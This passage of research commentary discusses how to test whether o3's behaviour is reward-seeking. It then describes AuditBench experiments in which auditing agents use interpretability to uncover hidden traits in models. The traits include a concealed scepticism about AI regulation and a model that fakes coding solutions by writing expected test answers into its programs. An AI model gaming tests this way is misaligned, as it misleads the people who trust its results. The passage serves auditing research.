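A hypothesis borrowed from human life can still be right, but it needs a test that it could fail. Reward-seeking resembles a student working for marks, and this resemblance doesn't weaken the o3 experiment. However, a test between two goals can't reveal a third that nobody considered. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models more than the grader does.

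Evidence from inside the network can suggest hypotheses that auditors would otherwise miss. One AuditBench model was sceptical about AI regulation, and an auditing agent found this in only one of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model. When the agent could also see which concepts were active in the network, it saw several related to AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight runs. In another model, the active concepts were related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover that the model was faking solutions by writing the expected test answers into its programs.
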